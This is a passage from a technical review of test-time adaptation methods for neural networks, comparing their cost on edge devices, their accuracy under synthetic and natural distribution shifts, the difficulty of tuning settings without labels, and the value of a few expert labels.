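A gradient step takes longer relative to inference on a device without a powerful GPU. Sreeram and colleagues ran a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Plain inference took 487 ms per batch, and Tent's update added 1,331 ms, or 2.7 times the inference time. On the RTX 4080, Tent's update roughly doubled the total time. SAR's update added 6.1 times the inference time on the Pi and 3.4 times on the GPU.

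Using new statistics raised accuracy from 61.3% to 77.2% with almost no overhead. Tent reached 79.7%, only 2.5 points higher, but took 3.7 times as long per batch on the Pi.

Memory can be the tighter limit. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) reports tests on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras with 7.3 GiB of memory shared between its processor and GPU. With a medium-sized vision transformer, methods that compute gradients by backpropagation fit in memory only with batches of 16 or fewer. This matters for methods like Tent, which need reasonably large batches to work well. *EmbodiTTA* (2025) also identifies batch size during backpropagation as the main memory bottleneck.

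*BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) found a much smaller effect. On a Raspberry Pi 4B, peak memory was 1.08 times that of the unadapted model for SHOT and 1.05 times for T3A, which adjusts only the final classifier and uses no gradients. The paper still describes the memory use of most of the training-based methods as significant. The ratios may be low because peak memory includes the program's software libraries as well as the model, so the extra memory is a small share of the total.

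The closest energy measurements come from ordinary fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes training an adapter for a 3-billion-parameter language model on a user's past data. Training took about 0.01 seconds and 0.04 joules per token, and a full battery charge supplied about 52,000 joules. If test-time training takes the same time and energy per token, ten steps on a 500-token prompt would take 50 seconds and 200 joules. A full charge would then last for about 260 prompts, not counting the energy used to write the answers. Fifty seconds per prompt seems too slow for a chat, though it might be acceptable for occasional difficult questions.

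### Making fewer updates

The easiest way to save time is to adapt only when it seems likely to help. In the original rotation experiments, about 80% of test images had a rotation loss below a chosen threshold. Sun and colleagues report that skipping these images would have little effect on accuracy, because the other 20% included most of the images the network got wrong. In the earlier example, this lowers the average from 640 to 128 forward passes per image, plus the computation needed to check each image's loss.

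In preliminary tests by Sun and colleagues, taking one larger step instead of ten worked almost as well, and it lowers the figure to 64. Combined with skipping, it would bring the average down to about 13, but they say they did not thoroughly verify either saving. Skipping also doesn't speed up the slowest cases, so a system with a strict deadline still has to allow time for a full update. Taking fewer steps doesn't work for every method, since TTT-MAE was clearly less accurate after ten steps than after 20.

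When a method works on batches, excluding some images may save no time. In measurements by Sreeram and colleagues, ETA, which excludes uncertain and repetitive images from its loss, took as long per batch as Tent. This is probably because the backward pass still runs over the whole batch, with zeros in place of the excluded images' gradients. To save time, the program would have to drop those images before the backward pass or skip whole batches. For language models, TLM trains only on surprising prompts, but this also saves little time because it skips few prompts.

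Another option is to adapt the model briefly and then freeze it. Sreeram and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 with one second of adaptation per corruption. After freezing, accuracy was 0.1% for every gradient-based method except SHOT-IM, a simpler form of SHOT, which reached 32.2%. SHOT-IM kept the source model's averages of the normalisation statistics. The other frozen models had switched to running averages built up over too few batches to be accurate.

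A vision transformer has no such averages, and freezing it early worked much better. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-R, where the unadapted model scored 59.5%.

| Time allowed for adaptation | ETA, accuracy (%) | SHOT-IM, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 60.2 | 64.9 |
| 20 seconds | 65.1 | 58.7 |
| 80 seconds | 65.6 | 52.7 |

ETA got nearly its full benefit in a quarter of the time. SHOT-IM was most accurate when run for the shortest time, and when run for the longest it was less accurate than the unadapted model. But nobody could tell from unlabelled images the best time to stop.

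Danilowski and colleagues recommend a similar pattern for phones and cameras, in which the model adapts occasionally on stored images, when the device has resources to spare, and stays frozen in between. However, a useful update needs many images. On CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise, SHOT multiplied the source model's accuracy by 1.74 with 256 images and by 2.74 with 8,192.

### Updating fewer layers

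Updating only a few parameters reduces the memory needed for gradients and optimiser state, but whether it also reduces the memory needed for activations depends on where those parameters are. If they are all in the last few layers, the backward pass can stop there, and the program doesn't need to store activations from earlier layers. The scales and shifts that Tent updates are spread through the whole network, so the backward pass has to run through nearly all of it. Restricting the update can also lower accuracy, as it did for Tent on VisDA-C.

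Several methods directly reduce the number of stored activations. EcoTTA (2023) freezes the original network and attaches small trainable networks, which need fewer stored activations. *EmbodiTTA* describes three others: MECTA uses a redesigned normalisation layer that updates only selected parameters, L-TTA adapts only the lightweight first layers, and SURGEON discards some of the stored activations, with a setting that trades accuracy for memory.

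Updating only the first layers saves much more time and memory if the program can calculate a useful loss from the early features. If the loss instead depends on the network's final prediction, as entropy does, its gradient has to pass back through every later layer to reach the first ones.

### Adapting without a backward pass

A method that uses only forward passes doesn't need to store activations for backpropagation, so it uses little more memory than plain inference. It can also run on hardware and low-precision models that don't support training.

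FOA, which Maharana and colleagues cite as an example of adaptation without backpropagation, saves memory but not necessarily time. It searches for a few added input vectors by trying candidates and keeping the better ones. Each candidate requires a forward pass, so a search over 28 of them takes about as much arithmetic as 28 predictions, compared with about three for a single gradient step.

ELaTTA, the method in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025), avoids most of that overhead by searching over a few coefficients that adjust the encoder's output. It adapts to one image at a time and resets after each. On a Raspberry Pi 5, one pass through a vision transformer's encoder took 652 ms, and the search added 87 ms, or 13%. ELaTTA's peak memory, 696 MB, was similar to FOA's, but ELaTTA ran much faster.

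Methods that need no search take even less time. The recalibration method for quantised networks with six-bit weights and activations took 1.07 times as long as plain inference on the Jetson, while methods with two forward passes took about twice as long. NEO added negligible time. Its developers tested it on devices from a Raspberry Pi 4B to a large data-centre GPU. *NEO* (2025) reports considerable improvements over no adaptation on a ResNet-50, but in Sreeram and colleagues' comparison the method gained only four points on that network without a time limit, while Tent gained almost 25. On a vision transformer, NEO was never the most accurate method without a time limit, but it was the most accurate in 81 of 225 timed tests.

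Forward-only search also works on larger models. *LiST* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model and a bank of task-specific LoRA adapters frozen, and searches for the best mixture of adapters for each input. Testing each candidate takes one or more forward passes through the model. If the best candidate doesn't improve the score enough, *LiST* uses a default mixture.

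Whether LiST's search is worth the time and memory depends on the task. Shao and colleagues report that, with the vision-language model LLaVA-V1.5-7B, LiST averaged 73.5 on eight tasks that already had their own adapters, while using the right adapter without a search averaged 73.4. On four tasks with no adapter of their own, LiST averaged 56.2, compared with 53.4 for MEMO and 45.5 for the original model.

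### Predicting the update

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, Khan, Ramji and colleagues (2026) train one to map a user's question to a LoRA adapter in a single forward pass. This method doesn't minimise a loss at test time, so it is not test-time training in the strict sense, but it also produces weights that depend on the input.

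The hypernetwork first receives the language model's internal vectors for the question. The model must then process the question again with the new adapter, because its earlier computations used the old weights. The extra computation is still far less than ten or more gradient steps would require.

The method moves computation from test time to an earlier training stage, which used about 1.3 million questions with their answers. It therefore needs the labelled data that test-time training is supposed to do without. The hypernetwork also adds about 300 million parameters (0.6 GB at 16 bits each) to language models that, in the experiments, have only 1 to 4 billion. It might predict poor updates for questions unlike any in its training data, whereas a gradient step is at least computed from the actual input.

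Khan and colleagues compared the predicted adapters with a single fixed LoRA adapter trained on the same data. Predicting one adapter directly did worse than the fixed adapter on three of the five language models. Training the hypernetwork to predict a range of possible adapters, then using their average, did better on all five, by 0.9 to 3.8 points over seven benchmarks.

Some of that gain does not depend on tailoring the weights to each question. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues averaged the adapters predicted for half of a benchmark's questions, and the averaged adapter remained effective on the other half. For a server, a shared adapter would be more efficient than a separate one for each request, because it needs no further predictions and everyone's questions can go through the same weights in one batch.

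## When adaptation helps, does nothing or does harm

Test-time updates are worth the extra computation only if they improve the model's predictions, and an average over a whole benchmark can hide the cases in which they don't. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) therefore measured the effect of adaptation separately on each of the 75 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10.

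They used a WideResNet trained on clean images and compared three methods: replacing the normalisation statistics without a gradient step, Tent, and their own version of EATA. For every condition, each method started with a fresh copy of the network and kept its updates across 10,000 images, processed in batches of 200. The table averages the results over the 15 corruptions.

| Severity | No adaptation, accuracy (%) | New statistics only | Tent | EATA |
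|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 79.7 |

Tent gained 13.3 points over all 75 conditions, 12.2 of them from the new statistics alone. The gains were largest on noise, at 26 to 28 points, and smallest on the weather corruptions, at about five.

Tent did worse than the unadapted network in six conditions, and the other two methods did worse in seven. All of these conditions were mild: brightness up to severity 3, slight fog, slight contrast changes and slight defocus blur. The unadapted network was already right on at least 90% of these images. The losses were small. At the lowest severity of brightness, new statistics lowered accuracy by 0.79 points and Tent lowered it by 1.14, so most of the loss came from replacing good stored statistics with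 estimates from 200 images.

Whether such losses matter depends on how common mild conditions are. The benchmark gives every severity equal weight, but most photographs are fairly clear. If Tent loses 1.14 points on the mild images in a stream and gains 24.9 points on the severely corrupted ones, which is its average gain at severity 5, it breaks even when about 4.4% of the images are severely corrupted. This assumes that the two kinds arrive in separate batches and that the updates for one don't affect the other.

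### A method that switched itself off

EATA's accuracy differed by only 0.09 points on average from using the new statistics alone, so its gradient steps had almost no effect. The more likely cause seems to be its filter for repetitive predictions, though Guha Majumdar and Saha suspect its filter for unreliable ones. The repetition filter drops an image if the cosine similarity between its predicted probabilities and their running average exceeds 0.05. With ten classes and a roughly even running average, that similarity is at least about 1/√10, or 0.32, so the filter would drop nearly every image after the first batch. With 1,000 classes the minimum is about 0.03, so confident predictions can pass.

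Guha Majumdar and Saha don't rank Tent above the other two methods, because the confidence intervals for the average gains overlap. But those intervals mostly reflect differences between the corruptions. Tent's average was 1.04 points higher than EATA's, and the mean absolute difference between them was 1.08 points, so Tent must have been ahead or nearly level in almost every condition. The result comes from one network and one dataset, and EATA might have ranked differently with a better threshold.

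### Choosing settings without labels

A user who meets a new shift has no labelled images, so they can't use them to check whether a threshold has disabled a method or a learning rate is too high. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, a 2021 study of self-training, found that final performance depended crucially on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, for every model and method it covered.

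In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) benchmarked about ten methods under the same conditions on many kinds of shift. They found it very difficult to choose settings for online adaptation because the result on each batch depends on all the updates before it, so a learning rate that looks best after ten batches can ruin performance after a thousand. They also found that the benefit of adaptation varied greatly with the quality of the source model, and that no method could handle every common type of shift, even with favourable settings.

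Those favourable settings were chosen using the test labels. Choosing them this way shows what a method could achieve with perfect tuning, but it favours methods with more settings to tune. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven papers that give their final settings without explaining how they were chosen, including the ones that introduced Tent, CoTTA, EATA, NOTE and SAR.

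Cygert and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on how each method's settings are chosen. They ran each method with at least eight combinations of learning rate, momentum and other settings, then applied several rules for selecting one combination. One rule selects the settings that leave the model most accurate on its original data, and another selects those that work best on a different corrupted dataset. Two others use only the test inputs, selecting the settings that give either the lowest-entropy predictions or the most consistent predictions across altered copies of an image. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, where the unadapted ResNet-50 scored 18.0%.

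| Rule for choosing settings | Tent, accuracy (%) | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original data | 28.0 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 24.2 |
| Accuracy on another corrupted dataset | 31.1 | 14.6 | 31.8 | 23.9 |
| Lowest entropy | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33.3 | 22.6 |
| Most consistent predictions | 29.8 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 24.4 |
| 100 labelled test images | 30.3 | 32.3 | 31.8 | 23.6 |
| All test labels | 31.4 | 36.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |

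EATA was the best of these four methods when settings were chosen using all the test labels, but it did worse than no adaptation when settings were carried over from another dataset. Choosing settings by low entropy worked very badly for Tent and EATA, which minimise entropy, because a collapsed model scores best on that measure. Choosing by consistency worked just as badly for AdaContrast, whose loss rewards consistency. Cygert and colleagues therefore suggest choosing settings by a measure that the method does not optimise.

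MEMO's accuracy hardly depended on the rule for choosing settings, because it resets the model after every image and so the damage from a poor setting can't accumulate. The other methods became harder to tune on longer streams. When Cygert and colleagues repeated CIFAR-100-C ten times, Tent reached 28.7% accuracy with settings carried over from another dataset and 60.4% with the best settings.

In most cases, 100 labelled images were enough to find settings within one point of the best. An accuracy measured on 100 images has a standard error of nearly five points, so it can't reliably show which of two good settings is better, but it can easily rule out a setting that has made the model collapse.

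Another approach is to use fixed settings. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which covers models of the brain's electrical activity, bases them on each method's defaults, because tuning them for each dataset would leak information from the hidden labels. This keeps the comparison fair, but defaults developed on images may suit brain recordings as badly as EATA's threshold suited data with ten classes.

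Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of the normalisation parameters with different optimiser settings and combine their predictions, so they don't have to pick one setting. With a vision transformer and one image at a time, this raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C by 2.2 points over DeYO. They also found that how far the weights had moved did not indicate how accurate the model was. In their repeated runs of DeYO, the most accurate model ended at a distance of 0.92 from the source model and the least accurate at 0.90.

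### From synthetic corruptions to natural shifts

Software applies the same kind of damage to every image in a corrupted test set, so one correction can help them all. Natural shifts are often less uniform. Cygert and colleagues' results show the difference even when every method has its best settings:

| Method | ImageNet-C, accuracy (%) | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
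| No adaptation | 18.0 | 36.2 | 54.7 | 58.7 |
| Tent | 31.4 | 38.9 | 52.2 | 58.9 |
| EATA | 36.0 | 43.1 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| SAR | 31.3 | 41.9 | 52.8 | 58.9 |
| AdaContrast | 33.3 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
| MEMO | 25.0 | 40.8 | 54.0 | 63.2 |

On DomainNet-126, which contains photographs, paintings and sketches, only AdaContrast beat the unadapted network. On ImageNetV2, a new collection of ordinary photographs, Tent, EATA and SAR gained little or nothing, but the two methods that train on altered copies of the images gained about four points. Each batch contained only ten images, which made the new normalisation statistics less accurate and probably hurt Tent, EATA and SAR on all four datasets.

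#### Audio

In *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise* (2025), Shao, Liao and colleagues turned one-second recordings of spoken words into images of their frequencies over time, to use methods designed for photographs. Rotating such an image makes no sense, so their version of the original method predicts whether the recording was shifted left, right or not at all.

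The test recordings have household noises mixed in. SpeechCommands contains 30 different words. AudioMNIST, a set of spoken digits, also has a natural shift, because its training speakers all have German accents and its test speakers include people with other accents. The table gives error before and after adaptation on recordings mixed with the sound of an exercise bike at the milder noise level. CoNMix, a more elaborate method, trains on the whole test set for many passes before predicting.

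| Method | AudioMNIST, error (%) | SpeechCommands, standard split | SpeechCommands, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 69.4 → 12.4 | 57.5 → 79.2 | 33.3 → 19.8 |
| Predicting time shifts | 55.4 → 51.5 | 8.5 → 10.9 | 9.0 → 12.0 |
| CoNMix, modified | 50.3 → 5.3 | 12.2 → 8.3 | 12.3 → 9.0 |

Tent removed most of the errors on AudioMNIST but added many on the standard split of SpeechCommands. It helped again on a random split of the SpeechCommands training data with the same noise. Recomputing the normalisation statistics without a gradient step produced the same pattern, so entropy minimisation wasn't the main cause. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to the distribution of the data. The standard test recordings may have arrived sorted by word, in which case each batch's statistics would mostly describe one or two words.

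CoNMix was the only method that helped on all three datasets, but Shao and colleagues modified it for two of them. The original version also did harm on SpeechCommands. They traced the harm to its pseudo-label loss by comparing error rates, then replaced that loss for SpeechCommands and removed it for AudioMNIST. A user without labels could not have made these changes, because measuring error rates requires labels.

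#### Emotion in speech

In speech emotion recognition, the shifts are between speakers and recording conditions, with no added noise. Dong, Jia and Dang (2026) tested 11 methods on two datasets in *Test Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition*. IEMOCAP has 12 hours of conversation between ten speakers, partly scripted and partly improvised. In RAVDESS, 24 actors say the same two sentences with different emotions.

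| Method | New speakers, IEMOCAP, accuracy (%) | New speakers, RAVDESS | Scripted to improvised | IEMOCAP to RAVDESS | RAVDESS to IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 67.1 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 37.8 | 50.0 |
| Tent | 66.6 | 72.5 | 50.8 | 37.4 | 50.0 |
| SUTA | 66.6 | 70.7 | 48.3 | 31.1 | 48.9 |
| CoTTA | 66.7 | 69.6 | 51.1 | 32.7 | 50.0 |
| AWMC | 67.1 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 37.8 | 50.0 |
| T3A | 67.1 | 72.5 | 51.1 | 43.8 | 50.2 |
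| LAME | 67.2 | 70.4 | 51.5 | 28.7 | 49.6 |
| FOA | 67.6 | 73.8 | 51.3 | 40.9 | 49.4 |

None of the eight methods that use backpropagation raised accuracy by more than 0.8 points on any of the five tasks, and the largest loss was 7.3 points. SUTA, an entropy-based method for speech recognition, reduced accuracy on all five tasks, while AWMC, a teacher-student method, left every score unchanged. The only gains above two points came from T3A and FOA, which don't use backpropagation, when the model was adapted from IEMOCAP to RAVDESS. LAME, which also doesn't use backpropagation, reduced accuracy by nine points on the same task.

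Dong and colleagues argue that methods based on entropy or pseudo-labels assume each input has one clear answer, whereas a voice can sound both sad and angry. That is plausible, but the network matters too. Its speech encoder, wav2vec 2.0, has no batch-normalisation layers, so it can't get the large gain that updating those layers' statistics brought on CIFAR-10-C. Dong and colleagues chose the methods' settings by grid search, so unsuitable defaults are a less likely explanation.

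#### Medical images

*EviATTA* (Chen, George and colleagues, 2026) adapted SAM-Med2D, a large pretrained model that outlines organs and tumours, to six medical datasets. The table gives Dice scores out of 100, which measure how well the predicted region overlaps with the correct one. The last two columns give the lowest and highest scores from six methods that use no labels, including Tent.

| Target | No adaptation | Tent | Lowest of six | Highest of six |
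|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, adults in sub-Saharan Africa | 82.3 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 84.1 |
| Brain tumours, children | 84.8 | 86.3 | 83.6 | 86.4 |
| Fetal head, ultrasound | 73.9 | 67.7 | 63.3 | 75.9 |
| Optic disc, retinal photographs | 81.1 | 85.7 | 79.4 | 87.3 |
| Prostate, MRI | 81.7 | 85.1 | 76.8 | 85.1 |
| Pancreas and its tumours, MRI | 73.8 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 75.8 |

Adaptation lowered the score in 13 of the 36 combinations of method and dataset. Tent raised it by more than three points on the optic disc and the prostate, lowered it by more than four on the fetal head and the pancreas, and had almost no effect on average. COME, a more conservative form of entropy minimisation, was the only method that never lowered the score, and raised it by 1.1 points on average.

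Chen and colleagues also gave the model a box around each target, drawn from the correct answer. Every method received these boxes, so the comparison is fair, but a clinic would have to supply its own. Unlike a reconstructed MRI image, an outline of a tumour also can't be checked against a scanner's measurements.

### The same inputs with different labels

Pure concept shift can't be detected from the inputs alone. Suppose a model flags patients whose systolic blood pressure is above 140, exactly as their doctors do, and the doctors then lower their threshold to 130. The patients' readings stay the same. If those readings are normally distributed with a mean of 125 and a standard deviation of 15, about 21% of them fall between the two thresholds, so the model's error rises from zero to about 21%.

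The doctors' decision changes neither the value nor the gradient of any label-free loss. A loss that happened to lower the model's threshold to 130 would also have lowered it if the doctors had kept the old rule, and the change would then have caused the 21% error.

Entropy minimisation would move the threshold in the wrong direction. If the model is least certain about patients near its threshold, it can lower its average entropy by moving the threshold to where there are fewer patients. Readings of 145 are rarer than readings of 140, so the threshold rises. With a threshold of 145, the model is wrong about 28% of patients under the new rule and 7% under the old one.

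A shift can also be visible without showing how to adapt to it. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark includes ColoredMNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits with two classes. In the usual version, a digit's shape indicates the right class for 75% of both training and test images, while its colour does so for up to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. On the test images, a model that relies on colour is confident but nearly always wrong, and minimising entropy makes it more confident.

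Unlabelled images are enough to detect a change, because shape and colour point to the same class in 70% of the training images (taking the 90% figure) and in 30% of the test images. They can't show whether colour or shape has stopped being a good guide to the class, because the images would be the same in either case.

Changes in class proportions are easier to detect, but most methods don't correct for them. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022), which introduced LAME, reports that under these changes, methods that change the network did no better than the unadapted model, while LAME, which adjusts only the outputs, did noticeably better.

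### Whether stronger models have less to gain

A model that already copes with a shift makes fewer mistakes for adaptation to correct. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent also removed a smaller share of the network's errors when the corruption was milder, 30% at severity 1 compared with 57% at severity 5. This comparison uses one network on easier and harder images, so a stronger network on hard images could behave differently.

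Zhang and colleagues' tests of MEMO on ImageNet-A suggest that adaptation can help models that are already robust. MEMO lowered error by 4.1 points for the small robust transformer and by 11.7 points for the network trained on Instagram photographs, which was more accurate before adaptation. A better model may gain more from seeing several versions of an image because it predicts them correctly more often. The 2021 study of self-training also found that adaptation could improve models already trained for robustness, and it recommended testing new methods on the most robust model available, since practitioners would use that one.

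Adaptation can fail even with a stronger model. Huzaifa and colleagues ran CoTTA on ImageNet-K, a set of sketches, with both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Its error was 69.9% with the ResNet and 98.2% with the transformer, although other methods did about as well or better with the transformer than with the ResNet. Good settings may not transfer between architectures. In the self-training study, the best results came from updating only the normalisation parameters in convolutional networks but every parameter in vision transformers. Someone who upgrades the source model may therefore have to tune the adaptation again, without labels.

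There is little evidence on the strongest current vision models. ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and the transformer that Huzaifa and colleagues used dates from 2020, but both were still standard test models in 2026. SAM-Med2D and wav2vec 2.0 were pretrained at large scale, and methods without labels helped them much less than they helped models tested on corrupted photographs.

### Buying a few labels

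In the blood-pressure example, if a doctor labelled ten random patients, there would be a 91% chance that at least one label differed from the model's prediction, whereas a million unlabelled readings would not reveal the change. In active test-time adaptation, the program requests correct labels from an expert for a few inputs as they arrive and trains on those labels along with a label-free loss.

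Huzaifa and colleagues propose WISE-ATTA, which uses at most one label per batch of 64 images. When there are too few labels for every batch, the method picks batches with unusually many confident predictions, on the theory that the model can make good use of a correction then. Within a batch, it chooses the image whose prediction differs most from that of a slowly changing average of the model. The table gives error rates. The results for natural shifts are for the vision transformer on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-K and ImageNet-A.

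| Method | Labels per batch | ImageNet-C without resets, error (%) | ImageNet-C, reset for each corruption | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 0 | 56.9 | 52.0 | 61.4 |
| HILTTA | 3 | 53.7 | 52.8 | 58.1 |
| EATTA | 1 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 58.0 |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3 | 51.6 | 56.6 |

When the model was reset at each change of corruption, labels made little difference, and ETA without labels did better than two of the methods with them. One label per batch lowered error by up to 3.6 points on the continuous stream and up to 4.8 points on the natural shifts. Unlabelled images seem to give a model most of what it needs to adapt to one uniform corruption, but less of what it needs for paintings and sketches.

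The first few labels helped most. On ImageNet-R, one label for every five batches lowered the ResNet's error from 58.0% to 53.9%. That is about 94 labels for 30,000 images in 200 classes, so more than half of the classes had no labelled example. The labels probably helped by keeping the unlabelled updates from going in a bad direction, since there were too few to have worked mainly by teaching the model what each class looks like.

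Chen and colleagues found larger gains on medical images. Their method, EviATTA, selects 10% of the images in each batch and asks an expert to label five pixels in each. Its average Dice score was 88.6, compared with 79.6 for the unadapted model and 81.5 for the best method without labels. Choosing the images and pixels at random and using a simpler training method gave 82.8, so much of the benefit depends on how a method selects and uses the labels.

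On the African brain scans, Chen and colleagues also measured how much the labels helped as hints and how much training on them helped. Giving SAM-Med2D the labelled points as extra input raised its score from 82.3 to 83.3. Training it to make the same prediction with fewer points as with more raised the score to 88.0. Most of the gain here came from the weight updates, whereas in the language-model experiments most of it came from the practice problems in the prompt.

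Labels could also help decide whether to adapt at all, but detecting a small drop in accuracy takes more labels than avoiding a collapse. Tent lowered accuracy on DomainNet-126 by about 2.5 points. Suppose adaptation makes some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, affecting 10% of the images in total. With 100 labels, the measured difference in accuracy between the adapted and unadapted models has a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is larger than the drop. It takes about 640 labels to reduce that error to half the drop.

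The experts also have to answer quickly. Huzaifa and colleagues found that active methods got much worse when labels arrived late, because the model had changed since the labels were requested.
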